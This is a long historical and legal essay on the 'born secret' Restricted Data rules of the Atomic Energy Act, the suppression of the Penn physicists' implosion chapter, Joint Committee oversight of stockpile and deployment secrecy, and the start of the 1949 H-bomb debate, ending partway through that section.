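# "Born secret" nuclear information, public debate, and the prospect of classifying frontier AI

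## How the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear information secret from its creation

The United States keeps official secrets under two separate systems. Ordinary classification rests on presidential orders. Information starts out open and becomes secret when an authorized official examines it, judges that its release would damage national security, and marks it. The second system covers nuclear information and rests on a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. Under both versions, information about nuclear weapons and the materials that fuel them is secret from the moment somebody produces it, without any decision by an official. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified", and the statute's term is Restricted Data.

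Ordinary classification requires a decision, and it also covers only the government's own information. Executive Order 12356, a presidential order of the 1980s, let officials classify only what the government owned, produced, commissioned or controlled, as quoted in a classification guide hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Officials could not use this rule to classify a published article or the view of a facility from a public road. President Carter's 1978 order was more explicit about private research. The House Committee on Government Operations recorded in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) that the order barred officials from classifying the results of non-government research unless the researcher had drawn on classified material or the government had acquired a proprietary interest.

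*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a chapter of Arvin Quist's handbook on security classification, treats Restricted Data as unique in two ways: information enters the category without any official act, and the information need not belong to the government. Officials can only remove information from the category, not add to it. Nuclear information therefore stays secret unless an official acts to release it, while ordinary information stays open unless an official classifies it.

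### Wartime secrecy and the drafting of the Act

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before the government took much interest in doing so. In February 1939, two months after German chemists split the uranium atom, Leo Szilard of Columbia University began asking colleagues in America, Britain and France to hold back papers on fission. His first attempts failed, partly because of trouble communicating with Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work. But by June 1940, the physicist Gregory Breit was running a committee that reviewed fission papers before journals printed them.

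One paper that American scientists withheld, on the absorption of neutrons by carbon, indicated that graphite would make an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German physicists made similar measurements but got them wrong, so they turned to heavy water, which they were short of throughout the war. Quist thinks the German program might have gone quite differently if they had seen the American result. This is a strong case for secrecy, though a counterfactual one. Withholding papers also had a drawback, because a Soviet physicist noticed how few articles on the atomic nucleus American journals were printing and concluded that the Americans had made the subject secret.

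The Army's Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, replaced these voluntary arrangements with military rules. General Leslie Groves, its director, insisted that each worker have only the information his task required. Civilian administrators had introduced this practice, called compartmentalization, before the Army arrived, and Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that it had done real damage. He thought American scientists should have realized in the autumn of 1940 that they could separate enough light uranium for bombs, but they learned it from the British in mid-1941. Quist observes in *Declassification of Atomic-Energy Information* that all atomic-energy information inside the project was already "born classified" in practice. Nobody gave much thought to which parts deserved secrecy until around the end of the war. In November 1945 Groves asked the project's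 senior scientists for the first rules on releasing some of the information.

Congress therefore inherited blanket secrecy with a new procedure for exceptions, and the statute it eventually passed has the same structure, though the first drafts did not. President Truman had urged rapid action in October 1945 because the bomb "involves forces of nature too dangerous to fit into any of our usual concepts" (quoted in Alex Wellerstein, *A tale of openness and secrecy*, 2012). But the War Department's proposal, the May-Johnson bill, handled secrecy in a fairly usual way. It would have let a new commission write guidelines on what was secret, as the Army and Navy did, and left the Espionage Act of 1917 to deal with leaks. Manhattan Project scientists who were tired of the Army lobbied against the bill, and by the end of 1945 it had lost Truman's support.

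On December 20, 1945, Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, introduced a rival bill that would put atomic energy under civilian control. Accounts differ on how it treated information. Quist describes an attempt to leave "basic scientific information" free while restricting "related technical information". Wellerstein (2013), in *Liminal 1946*, a history of that year's nuclear politics, holds that the original bill had no secrecy provisions. Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes a section of the bill on "Dissemination of Information" that called for release "with the utmost liberality". In all three accounts, the bill was far more open than the law Congress passed.

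In February 1946 Groves leaked to the press the story of Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet defector whose evidence had exposed a spy ring in Canada. According to Wellerstein, Groves himself was not very worried, because he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought important. But the story alarmed Congress, and in April McMahon's committee added the section on Restricted Data. In June the House added FBI investigations of employees with access and raised the maximum penalty to death. Legislators had also found it hard to separate basic science from technical know-how, so the final text covered both. Truman signed the Act on August 1, 1946. The following January a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army, with a Joint Committee of both houses of Congress to oversee it.

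Wellerstein traces the odd form of the secrecy section to a drafting problem. The drafters wanted a commission that could enforce secrecy but could not make things secret at will. After several awkward attempts, they wrote the statute to make the whole field secret and gave the Commission only the power to declassify parts of it. Wellerstein calls this "too-clever-by-half" and thinks the result was much worse than the May-Johnson bill. The scientists who had fought that bill did not fight this one. Their movement had lost momentum, and they wanted some law passed that did not put the military in charge of everything.

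### What counts as Restricted Data

The definition in Section 10 of the U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* opens with "all data concerning" and then names three subjects.

The first category is "the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons". Manufacture covers how to build a bomb. Utilization, read literally, also covers what the armed forces would do with one, which a voter or a senator might want to discuss without any interest in building one. The second category is "the production of fissionable material", meaning the enriched uranium and plutonium that sustain a chain reaction. It covers the plants that separate uranium isotopes, the reactors that breed plutonium and the chemistry that extracts it. The third is "the use of fissionable material in the production of power", meaning nuclear electricity. No nuclear power station existed in 1946, so Congress had restricted the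 technical knowledge of a civilian industry before the industry existed.

The definition of Restricted Data excludes data that the Commission determines "may be published without adversely affecting the common defense and security". The rest of the definition is based on subject matter and does not mention who found the fact, who paid for the work, whether anyone marked a document, or whether disclosure would do harm. On a plain reading, even a trivial fact about bomb manufacture is Restricted Data until the Commission determines that it may be published.

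In the same section, Congress also directed the Commission to permit and encourage the spread of scientific and technical information, to provide the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" on which science depends. McMahon knew that this instruction conflicted with the law's secrecy rules. He said at the time that the search for a policy between the extremes would produce rational discussion, but Wellerstein clearly does not accept that explanation.

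### From discovery to release

Producing new information about nuclear weapons was not an offense. Section 6 of the Act prohibited building or acquiring an atomic weapon without the Commission's authority, but stated that it was not intended to prohibit weapons research. Section 7 required no license for research and development on nuclear equipment. However, anyone who made an invention or discovery useful for producing fissionable material, or for using it in a weapon, had to send the Commission a complete description. This was generally due within sixty days of finishing the work or of first having reason to see its use. The person could file a patent application instead. Anyone who willfully failed to comply could be imprisoned for up to two years.

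Information covered by the Act was secret without a stamp, a letter or an official's review, even if only its author knew it existed. The rationale, according to Quist, was that a newly discovered fact might matter so much to national security that it needed immediate and absolute control. He also quotes Donald Woodbridge, a former classification officer for an Energy Department contractor, who said of the phrase "born classified" that the words "give the professional classificationist unanswerable authority."

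Access to Restricted Data required a clearance. The FBI first had to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of the Commission's employees and of people working for its contractors and licensees. For contractor and licensee workers, the Commission then had to determine that their access would not endanger the common defense and security. Congress allowed people with wartime access to keep it while their investigations were pending.

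The penalties depended on the discloser's state of mind. Anyone who communicated Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation faced up to twenty years in prison, or life imprisonment or death if the intent was to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. Anyone who communicated it with "reason to believe" that it would be used for either purpose faced up to ten years. These clauses applied to a person who held the information "lawfully or unlawfully", so innocent acquisition was no defense. Prosecution required the express direction of the Attorney General, and the section did not punish a disclosure that the speaker had no reason to think would hurt the country.

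Section 16 let the Commission try to stop a disclosure in advance, rather than rely on punishment afterward. If the Commission judged that someone was about to violate the Act, it could ask a court for an order forbidding the violation. Such an order is a prior restraint when it applies to an article or a book. The government sought one against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979. In *'Born Classified'*, the press lawyer James Goodale (1979) explained that, under the government's theory, it did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information. It only had to show that the material met the statutory definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the statute required.

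An official had to make a decision about the information itself only when considering its release. The Commission adopted the Manhattan Project's procedure, in which an author submitted a paper and expert reviewers compared it with written declassification guides. A reviewer who foresaw any adverse effect on defense had no statutory basis for weighing it against the benefits of publication. For decades officials also understood that a declassified fact could not be made secret again, which gave a cautious reviewer another reason to refuse.

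In 1947, a physicist at a state university who had never held a clearance and took no federal money could lawfully use published papers to calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs. Her notebook would then contain Restricted Data, as she could tell from the definition, which plainly covered the manufacture of weapons. If the result counted as a discovery useful in making a weapon, she would have to report it. She could not patent it, because Congress had abolished patents on inventions useful solely for weapons, but she could ask the Commission for an award.

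It is less clear what she may do with the notebook. Quist reads the Act as prohibiting her from telling anyone about her result without authorization, and perhaps even from keeping it. The 1946 criminal clauses are narrower. They do not punish innocent possession, and telling a trusted colleague would probably not meet the "reason to believe" standard. Publishing a journal article that foreign weapons scientists could read might well meet it, and if she announced her plan to publish, the Commission could go to court before she did so. Her safest course is to ask permission, but she would learn something from the reply either way, since an objection to one paragraph would strongly suggest that the paragraph is correct.

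If she had instead found a new way to track submarines, a rule like President Carter's would not have let any official classify it. The government would have needed another way to restrict her, such as a secrecy order on a patent application.

### The "Philadelphia Story"

Something close to this example had already happened. In the fall of 1945 nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, five faculty members and four graduate students, set out to learn how the atomic bomb worked. All had worked on radar during the war and had no connection with the Manhattan Project. William Stephens, an assistant professor of physics, organized seminars in which each member of the group covered an unfamiliar topic. They used the prewar literature and the Smyth report, the government's technical history of the bomb project, which was published three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Early in 1946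 they turned their notes into a book, *Nuclear Fission and Atomic Energy*.

The book was dense and technical, but its purpose was political. Some in Congress wanted tight controls, and scientists were arguing against them that there was no atomic secret to keep. The chairman of the physics department wrote in the introduction that any physicist of any nation could have learned what was in the book by taking the trouble to rework the Smyth report and the published papers.

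Chapter 11 caused the trouble. The Smyth report had mentioned only the obvious way to set off a bomb, shooting one piece of fissile material into another. The Pennsylvania group described a second method, compressing the core by "a spherically symmetrical implosion". They had unknowingly given a simplified account of the design that the Army had tested in New Mexico and used at Nagasaki. The word "implosion" was taboo inside the atomic establishment, and officials did not declassify the idea until 1951.

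McGraw-Hill, the publisher, showed the manuscript to two outside critics, who warned that the War Department would probably consider parts of it classified. The authors held a press conference to denounce censorship, but then agreed to send the book to the War Department. The Declassification Office had never before considered a work from outside the project. Two senior Los Alamos scientists, Norris Bradbury and John Manley, read the chapter and agreed that it violated their guides. Bradbury nevertheless advised the government to say only that the book did not involve project work. He pointed out that the government could tell the authors to leave out bomb assembly altogether, but that any more precise request would itself reveal secrets.

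Groves rejected that advice. In July 1946 William Hutchinson, the head of the Declassification Office, went to Philadelphia twice. He accused the physicists of having seen secret reports, because they knew the rate of plutonium production and the word "implosion". Stephens replied that the rate came from Niels Bohr by way of *The New York Times* and that the word was in Webster's dictionary. Hutchinson offered War Department approval if they dropped the section on bomb design and threatened a letter of objection to their publisher if they did not. They dropped the section and asked Groves for a letter saying that they were not under suspicion, but he declined.

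The authors had agreed to cut the section from chapter 11 in July 1946, days before Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. In early 1947, William Parsons, the naval officer who had armed the Hiroshima bomb in flight, heard about the book from young Pennsylvania physicists over drinks. He found the old draft of the chapter in the files and, not knowing about the cut, feared that the new commissioners could be liable under the Act if they let the section appear. He also suspected that the authors had tested their guesses on former Los Alamos physicists, which he called "a most effective and unfair form of spying."

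If the section was Restricted Data, so was every copy already in circulation. The authors had sent out thirty or forty copies, and the publisher had lost the list of recipients. An FBI agent suggested that Stephens reconstruct the list from memory, but Stephens first wanted to know what would happen to the people on it. In February 1948 the Commission refused to approve the book in its present form. It finally appeared late that year, with chapter 11 breaking off before any specifics of bomb design, and hardly anyone noticed. Robert Vought, who had worked on the book as a graduate student, did have to defend his part in it at a clearance hearing.

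The episode is an inconclusive test of the law, because no court ruled on anything and the authors made the main deletion by agreement, months before the Act took effect. It is better evidence of how such a rule affects people who want to stay out of trouble. The government withheld a short account of implosion from American readers, with no clear benefit, since the Soviet Union had mastered the technique well before officials declassified it. The authors had claimed that capable outsiders could work out the bomb for themselves, but the deletion left readers in 1948 without the proof, which was chapter 11.

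### What the 1954 Act changed, and what remains

By the early 1950s the third part of the definition was getting in the way of American companies that wanted to build power reactors. It also hindered President Eisenhower's plan to share civilian nuclear technology with friendly countries, which he announced to the United Nations in December 1953 as Atoms for Peace. Congress had already opened a narrow exception for other nations in *Public Law 235* (1951). In August 1954 it replaced the whole Act, making what look like small changes to the wording on information.

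| | 1946 Act | 1954 Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons | manufacture or utilization | design, manufacture or utilization |
| Nuclear fuel | fissionable material | special nuclear material |
| Civilian use | production of power | production of energy |
| Test for declassification | publication would not adversely affect defense and security | publication would pose no undue risk to defense and security |
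| Stated reasons for spreading information | scientific progress | scientific and industrial progress, public understanding, a larger fund of technical information |

The most important change was the new test of "undue risk." The phrase implies that some risk is acceptable, so officials could weigh possible harm against the benefits of release. Quist credits this wording with much of the declassification that followed. Congress also required a continuous review of Restricted Data to find information that could be released.

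Companies needed more than published papers, but the Act had no express provision for commercial access. In April 1955 the Commission started its Access Permit Program, which let businesses obtain Restricted Data on civilian uses of atomic energy. It also created the "L" clearance, a lesser version of the full "Q" clearance, for people who needed only Confidential information. These changes gave more people access to the information but no more freedom to discuss it in public.

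The 1954 Act also created an intermediate category for information that related mainly to the military use of atomic weapons. The Commission and the Defense Department could jointly move such information out of the Restricted Data category so that soldiers with ordinary military clearances could see it. Officials later named the new category Formerly Restricted Data, although the information in it is still secret. Both agencies must agree to publish it, and the president decides if they disagree.

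Through all this, nuclear information remained born secret. The Commission's power over it passed in 1975 to the Energy Research and Development Administration and in 1977 to the Department of Energy, which still holds it. The policy section remains in the federal code as *42 USC 2161* and still refers to "the Commission". In 1981 Congress added a power for the department to restrict certain unclassified nuclear information, including some weapons data that it had already declassified. Officials had come to regret some of the declassifications of the previous decades, particularly after India's nuclear explosion of 1974, and could not reverse them.

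In practice the department has moved partly toward ordinary classification. Under rules it issued in 1998, officials should presume that fourteen areas of information are unclassified and six are classified, and should not "classify" information when there is significant doubt about the need. Quist objects that the Act leaves officials nothing to classify, because a fact that fits the definition is already secret and they can lawfully decide only whether to release it. He may well be right about the statute, but the rules suggest that even the department finds it difficult to run a system in which nobody decides what is secret.

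### Whether Congress meant to cover private ideas

This does not settle whether Congress meant the law to cover the university physicist's notebook. The broad reading takes the text literally, so the law covers "all data" and its penalties apply to "whoever" has it. Some lawyers and officials read the law this way from the start, and the Commission later acted on the same view.

Congress's reasons for writing the law broadly also support this reading. Legislators worried that the Espionage Act was too weak to protect atomic information. A government employee could go to prison for leaking a secret, but the Act seemed not to cover scientists who had never held a clearance, and newspapers were almost never prosecuted. Legislators also decided that weapons, atomic power and basic science were too closely connected for separate rules. And if the fear is that one new fact could change the balance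 of power, it hardly matters who discovers it. A rule that applies only after an official finds the fact and marks it secret leaves the fact unprotected until then, and perhaps permanently in private research, where no official is present.

That is a serious argument, but the entanglement of science and weapons is a reason to define the restricted category broadly, not to make everything in it secret automatically. The speed argument does support automatic secrecy, but only for a discoverer who knows the law, recognizes the result's significance and chooses to keep quiet. Szilard's colleagues kept quiet in 1940 without a statute requiring it.

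A 1980 *George Washington Law Review* article, "The Dangers of Government Information Controls", makes the opposing case at length. The House Committee reprinted it with its report. The article concedes that the definition is broad enough to include private work, but finds considerable evidence, in the rest of the Act and in related materials, that Congress thought of Restricted Data as information that the government owned and controlled. Where the 1946 hearings touched on private information, they concerned scientists, and the article finds no sign that Congress realized the injunction section could stop a newspaper or magazine from publishing. It also relies on *Greene v. McElroy*, a 1959 Supreme Court case about a security clearance, for the principle that courts should not read a law as authorizing constitutionally doubtful action unless Congress clearly said so.

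Wellerstein offers a simpler explanation for the silence: the drafters were not thinking about private Restricted Data at all, because the Act gave the Commission a monopoly over most nuclear technology and the field was already nationalized in practice. This is persuasive for industry but fits less well with the patent section, where Congress evidently did imagine private inventors, since it required "any person" with a useful weapons discovery to report it. But the patent section also shows that when legislators had private inventors in mind, they wrote specific duties for them, with compensation attached. Section 10 contains no such provisions.

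The law review article argues that even if the Act does cover private information, the government has no authority to impose clearance rules on it, and only the espionage provisions apply. On that view, the physicist may keep her notebook and talk to uncleared colleagues, so long as she has no reason to believe that the information will be used to harm the country. On Quist's view, she may do neither, even if she has no such reason. More than thirty years after the Act was passed, Congress had still not said which reading was correct.

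The government has mostly avoided confrontations over privately developed nuclear information. The Commission once proposed rules to restrict "extremely sensitive" data developed independently of the government, and RAND submitted comments in *Proposed AEC Rules on Private Restricted Data*. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop their private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and all four complied. They had begun the work under access permits, so they already had ties to the government and something to lose by refusing.

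The Department of Energy's 1998 rules finally treated privately generated information separately. Such information could become Restricted Data only if the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy personally decided so in writing, and neither could delegate the decision. This is very close to ordinary classification, in which a named official makes a decision about a particular piece of information, although the statute still makes the information secret from its creation. The Secretary made the first such decision on June 26, 2001, ruling that certain privately generated information about SILEX, a laser process for separating isotopes, was Restricted Data.

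## What Congress was told about nuclear weapons, 1946–1977

Unlike physicists, who could work out nuclear secrets for themselves, members of Congress voting on the atomic program depended on what officials told them. Under the 1946 Act, officials informed eighteen legislators, the members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy.

*9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 history by the Congressional Research Service, describes the committee as almost a one-chamber legislature inside a two-chamber Congress. It had nine members from each house, with no more than five of the nine from the same party. In 1947, about one in thirty of Congress's 531 members sat on it. Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican senator who first proposed a joint committee, had argued in 1945 that the executive branch would trust a small group with secrets more readily than a large one. During the war, officials had hidden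 the Manhattan Project's money in the budgets of several agencies, and only four committee chairmen had reviewed the requests.

Section 15 of the Act required the Commission to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently informed" about its activities. Both houses had to send the committee every bill that dealt mainly with atomic energy, and it was the only permanent joint committee in modern times that could report bills back to them. Its members also reconciled the bills when the House and Senate passed different versions, though only four of the yearly authorization bills between 1958 and 1977 needed this. In 1954 Congress required the Defense Department to keep the committee informed too, ordered other agencies to answer its questions on atomic energy, and let it classify its own papers. The committee had about twenty staff, while the 1946 rules limited most standing committees to ten.

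Members of Congress outside the Joint Committee voted on the results of its work. The Commission at first had a permanent authorization to spend, so the only regular yearly vote was on appropriations. From 1951, up to three senators from the Joint Committee sat in when the Senate Appropriations Committee considered the atomic budget. The House never made a similar arrangement, so its Appropriations Committee had no formal link to the better-informed Joint Committee, which it reportedly regarded as an "irresponsible newcomer." In 1963 Congress assigned the Joint Committee to review the Commission's whole budget. The committee presented both houses with a single agreed bill, which they seldom amended.

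Much of this work took place in closed sessions. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1974) attributed these sessions to the Act's security requirements and reported that a majority of its hearings had been public "in recent years", which suggests that most earlier hearings had been closed. Counting hearings also overstates openness, because a session on preserving food with radiation counts as much as one on the weapons stockpile.

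### The size of the stockpile

On January 31, 1949, Brien McMahon, who had just returned as the committee's chairman, told the Economic Club of Detroit that he did not know whether the United States had five, fifty or five hundred atomic bombs, or how fast the Commission was making more. He said that only the commissioners, high-ranking officers and "a few others" knew. The speech survives in McMahon's FBI file, and the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) quotes it at length.

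The United States had nine nuclear weapons during the debate on the 1946 Act, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 117-959*, a 2022 session on nuclear weapons management. The commissioners who took over the following year probably inherited parts for seven bombs, none of them assembled. Figures declassified since then put the stockpile at about fifty in the middle of 1948. Legislators voting on money for more plutonium could not tell whether the existing arsenal was large or almost nonexistent.

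The Act hid the figure from McMahon's audience and nearly all of his colleagues, but not from him. Section 15 gave the congressional committee a legal right to an answer. During the debate on the law, Vandenberg had said it would be unsatisfactory if the committee met "a single closed door", according to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy)'s *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978).

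McMahon more likely lacked a number because committee members had chosen not to ask, or not to be told, than because the Commission had refused him. Members who did not know the number could not leak it or be blamed if it got out. This explanation is an inference from the law and the committee's habits. A refusal would have broken a law of which McMahon was the principal author, and he could have complained about it in Detroit. The Congressional Research Service also describes the committee as relatively passive from 1947 through 1949.

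The danger of publishing the number was a real reason to keep it from the public, but no reason for the chairman of the oversight committee to go without it. Fifty bombs were probably fewer than most people imagined, and Soviet planners would have liked to know that. McMahon had not decided whether to favor publication, although he thought the question went to "the very heart of our democratic system of government."

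The committee became far more assertive after the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, when McMahon pressed for a hydrogen bomb. The stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to a declassified figure in the Federation of American Scientists' *(Still) Secret US Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Reduced*. The government did not officially announce a current total to the public until May 2010, thirty-three years after Congress abolished the committee.

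### The Fermi reactor

In 1956 the Commission withheld a report on a proposed civilian nuclear power station. A group of companies led by Detroit Edison had applied to build the station, later named after Enrico Fermi, on Lake Erie about thirty miles from Detroit. It would use a fast breeder reactor, designed to produce more fuel than it consumes. The Commission's panel of safety experts had written to it about the novel design as early as July 1955, according to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962).

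In June 1956 the panel advised that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. The Commission, chaired by Lewis Strauss, did not publish the advice. Thomas Murray, a commissioner who often disagreed with Strauss, told members of Congress about it. Clinton Anderson, then the Joint Committee's chairman, asked for the report. The Commission offered it on condition that the committee keep it confidential, and Anderson refused. In August the Commission issued a construction permit.

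The Commission withheld the report, which concerned the safety of a civilian power plant near a large city, as internal advice and not under the born-secret rule. The usual defense of such confidentiality is that advisers are franker in private, and Strauss used a similar argument to protect his own advice to President Eisenhower. But the people around Detroit, who had the most at stake, had no other way to learn what the panel thought.

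Anderson also turned down information, though for a better reason than McMahon seems to have had. If he had accepted the report in confidence, he would have known about the doubts but been unable to tell anyone in Michigan. This was a general weakness of the committee's privileged access, since its members could learn almost anything but could not explain their conclusions on secret matters to voters, or even to most of Congress.

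Congress changed the rule in September 1957 through the Price-Anderson Act, a law better known for limiting the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. The act gave the safety panel a statutory basis, required it to review applications for power reactors, and required its reports to go into the public record, except for any classified parts. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), on a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio, shows that the panel was reporting to Strauss under the amended law by November.

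The new law did not stop the Fermi plant. Labor unions fought the permit as far as the Supreme Court, which upheld it in 1961. In October 1966 a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant and part of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The commissioners had read the panel's doubts and approved the plant anyway, so the accident does not prove that secrecy led to a bad decision. Publishing the doubts might have changed only how many people could object.

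Congress might never have heard of the report if the committee's chairman had been on friendlier terms with the Commission, since he could easily have accepted it in confidence and said nothing. But Anderson and Strauss had been at odds since 1953, over public power and over what Strauss would tell the committee. When Strauss sought confirmation as secretary of commerce in 1959, Anderson took the unusual step of testifying against him, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

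### Where the weapons were

By 1969 the United States had thousands of nuclear weapons in other countries, and senators responsible for defense and foreign policy did not know which countries. That February the Senate Foreign Relations Committee announced a subcommittee to examine American military commitments abroad. Its chairman was Stuart Symington of Missouri, a former secretary of the Air Force and a senior member of the Armed Services Committee. His staff of two traveled to 23 countries, and by July 1970 the subcommittee had held 37 days of hearings.

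That month Symington told the Senate that the United States had made "clandestine agreements" to store nuclear weapons in other countries, a practice he thought greatly increased the chances of nuclear war. The speech is in the Congressional Record's *U.S. Commitments Abroad and the Military Procurement Authorization Bill* (1970). J. William Fulbright, who chaired the full committee, added that the administration had told ambassadors not to discuss certain subjects, particularly nuclear weapons. One ambassador had refused to testify unless the committee burned the stenographic tapes and left the only record with the State Department.

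General David Burchinal, the deputy commander of American forces in Europe, came to the subcommittee with secret written instructions about what to avoid. He said he could not tell the senators which European countries held the 7,000 American tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons there. Asked to explain briefly why far fewer would not deter an attack, he replied, "No; I would prefer not to." Symington requested a copy of the instructions. David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, refused, writing that most of the topics were "not normally discussed outside the Executive Branch", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1971).

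The statute hid the locations from the public. According to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, the numbers and locations of weapons have been classified as Formerly Restricted Data, the military category that Congress created in 1954. But the executive branch chose to withhold the locations from a Senate subcommittee, and Packard's reasons, as the newsletter reports them, did not rest on the Atomic Energy Act. The Act also gave the Joint Committee a stronger right to Pentagon information than the Foreign Relations Committee had.

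Symington therefore joined the Joint Committee in 1971, when he had already served eighteen years on Armed Services. According to a *New York Times* account quoted by the Congressional Research Service, he learned only then how many nuclear weapons the military had, where they were, and how the Pentagon purchased them. Joining the committee did not make him more trustworthy, so the earlier refusals can hardly have been based on doubts about whether he could keep a secret.

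When the subcommittee tried to publish its hearings on Taiwan, officials cut information that a potential enemy probably already had, on the ground that printing it might cause political problems. They also cut facts that had once been public but had since embarrassed a friendly government. Officials could reasonably defend keeping such information from the public, since an ally might have had to send the weapons home if its own voters had found out about them. But that is a much weaker reason for withholding it from a closed hearing of the Senate committee responsible for treaties.

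Senators still had to vote on that year's defense budget of about $72 billion. Symington argued that Congress could not fit the budget to commitments "about which it knows nothing." William Proxmire of Wisconsin suggested that senators with such poor information should simply limit the total. He mentioned a cut of $9 billion but was not sure it was realistic. Because of the secrecy, senators could vote for a smaller sum but could not weigh one deployment against another, since they did not know where the weapons were.

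As chairman of the military subcommittee of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, Symington tried to make a little more information public. The Joint Committee published an April 1973 hearing as *Military Applications of Nuclear Technology* (1973). Symington and Senator Edmund Muskie then announced hearings on nuclear weapons policy for March 1974, according to the Congressional Record's *Hearings*. But the locations of the weapons stayed secret. More than forty years later, the National Security Archive's *7,00 Warheads in NATO’s Forces* (2015) reported that the government still treated the deployment of nuclear weapons in Italy, Turkey, the Netherlands and Belgium as an official secret.

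### Guardians of the atom

Harold Green and Alan Rosenthal, who studied the Joint Committee in 1961 and published *Government of the Atom* in 1963, judged it probably the most powerful congressional committee in the nation's history. Defenders of the committee like to quote this, but Green and Rosenthal also made serious criticisms. They found that the committee and the executive tended to settle important questions by negotiation, without much public discussion or congressional debate, and that other members of Congress usually saw one finished proposal with no alternative. They also found that the committee was largely free of control by Congress, though it was supposed to be Congress's agent.

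In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that Americans had adopted "guardianship" for nuclear weapons without ever deciding to. The term comes from Plato's idea that a minority with superior knowledge should rule. Good guardians would need technical knowledge, and they would also need to know which goals are worth pursuing and which risks are worth taking. Dahl denied that expertise in weapons gives anyone special authority on those goals and risks. Decisions about nuclear strategy involve both technical and moral judgments, so a government cannot hand the technical part to experts and keep the moral part for the voters. Dahl's proposed remedies included a panel of randomly chosen citizens who would study an issue at length and give advice.

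Dahl's argument only partly fits the Joint Committee. Voters elected all eighteen members, both parties had seats, and the committee had enough power and information to fight the executive branch, as it did with Strauss. Its reputation also lasted. The CIA's *The Precedent of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* notes that Senator Mike Mansfield cited it as a precedent for supervising intelligence. The commission on the September 11 attacks suggested it as a model again in 2004. Its appeal is easy to understand if the alternative was a dozen poorly informed committees.

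The committee used its knowledge to push for more nuclear technology. Its admirers credit it with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb, saving the first nuclear submarine from a hostile Navy, and most of the civilian power program. Green and Rosenthal wrote of its "positive sense of mission", and Symington was reportedly shocked on joining to find how close it was to the Commission and the Pentagon. Such a committee was well placed to notice when the executive branch moved too slowly, but much less likely to ask whether it should move at all. Asking that required a skeptic with access, which the most persistent skeptic in the Senate did not have until 1971.

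The rest of Congress shares the blame. Green and Rosenthal found that relatively few members knew much about the atomic program or took a strong interest in it, though they could legally read the committee's public hearings on reactors and, in 1957, on fallout. Still, secrecy probably encouraged the lack of interest, because members who could not see the important papers had little to gain from studying the others.

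### Why Congress abolished the committee

The committee lost its power mainly because of nuclear power. By the early 1970s critics objected that the Commission promoted nuclear power while also regulating its safety, and some of the committee's own members had begun to worry about the risks. In 1973 Dixie Lee Ray, the Commission's new chair, reorganized its staff without the committee's approval, which her predecessors would hardly have dared to do. The following year Congress replaced the Commission with two agencies, one for regulation and one for research and development. The House also gave its Interior Committee oversight of non-military nuclear energy.

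In 1976 Common Cause, a citizens' lobbying group, called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry." Liberals in the House wanted to slow the growth of nuclear power and pay more attention to public health and the spread of weapons, but the committee obstructed them. House Democrats stripped it of power in January 1977, and both houses abolished it on August 5.

Congress did reuse the committee's right to be kept "fully and currently informed." In the 1970s it set up intelligence committees in both houses and copied those words into their rules.

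## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

The Joint Committee's admirers counted the hydrogen bomb among its achievements, but the committee was one of several small groups that argued over the weapon in secret between October 1949 and January 1950. The bomb would get its energy from fusing the nuclei of heavy hydrogen, and an ordinary atomic bomb would ignite it. Physicists in the Manhattan Project had studied the idea, which they called the Super, since 1942, but in 1949 they still did not know how to build one.

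The argument began with the Soviet atomic test of August 1949. According to *The leak that brought the H-bomb debate out of the cold* (Wellerstein, 2021), Truman at first wanted to keep the discovery secret, but David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman, and other advisers persuaded him to announce it on September 23. In an October 5 memorandum, Commissioner Lewis Strauss urged his colleagues to respond with a "quantum jump", an intensive effort on the Super that might cost as much as the first atomic bombs. Strauss later wrote in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949) that he believed this memorandum had set off the review. Senator McMahon and the physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez were soon lobbying for the same effort.

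### Who took part

At Strauss's request, the Commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee, a panel of nine outside experts chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. Eight of the nine met in Washington on October 29 and 30; the ninth, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe. None of the eight would endorse a high-priority program.

The five commissioners then split, and they sent Truman their views on November 9. Ten days later he asked Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson to advise him as a special committee of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and military policy.

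| Group | Members | What they had to go on | Advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General Advisory Committee | 9 (8 present) | the physics of the bomb; briefings from diplomats, intelligence staff and generals | all 8 against an all-out program |
| Atomic Energy Commission | 5 | the advisers' report; the Commission's own weapons data | 3 against; 2 for, if a secret approach to Moscow failed |
| Joint Committee | 18 | talks with the Commission; a subcommittee's visit to the laboratories | McMahon strongly for |
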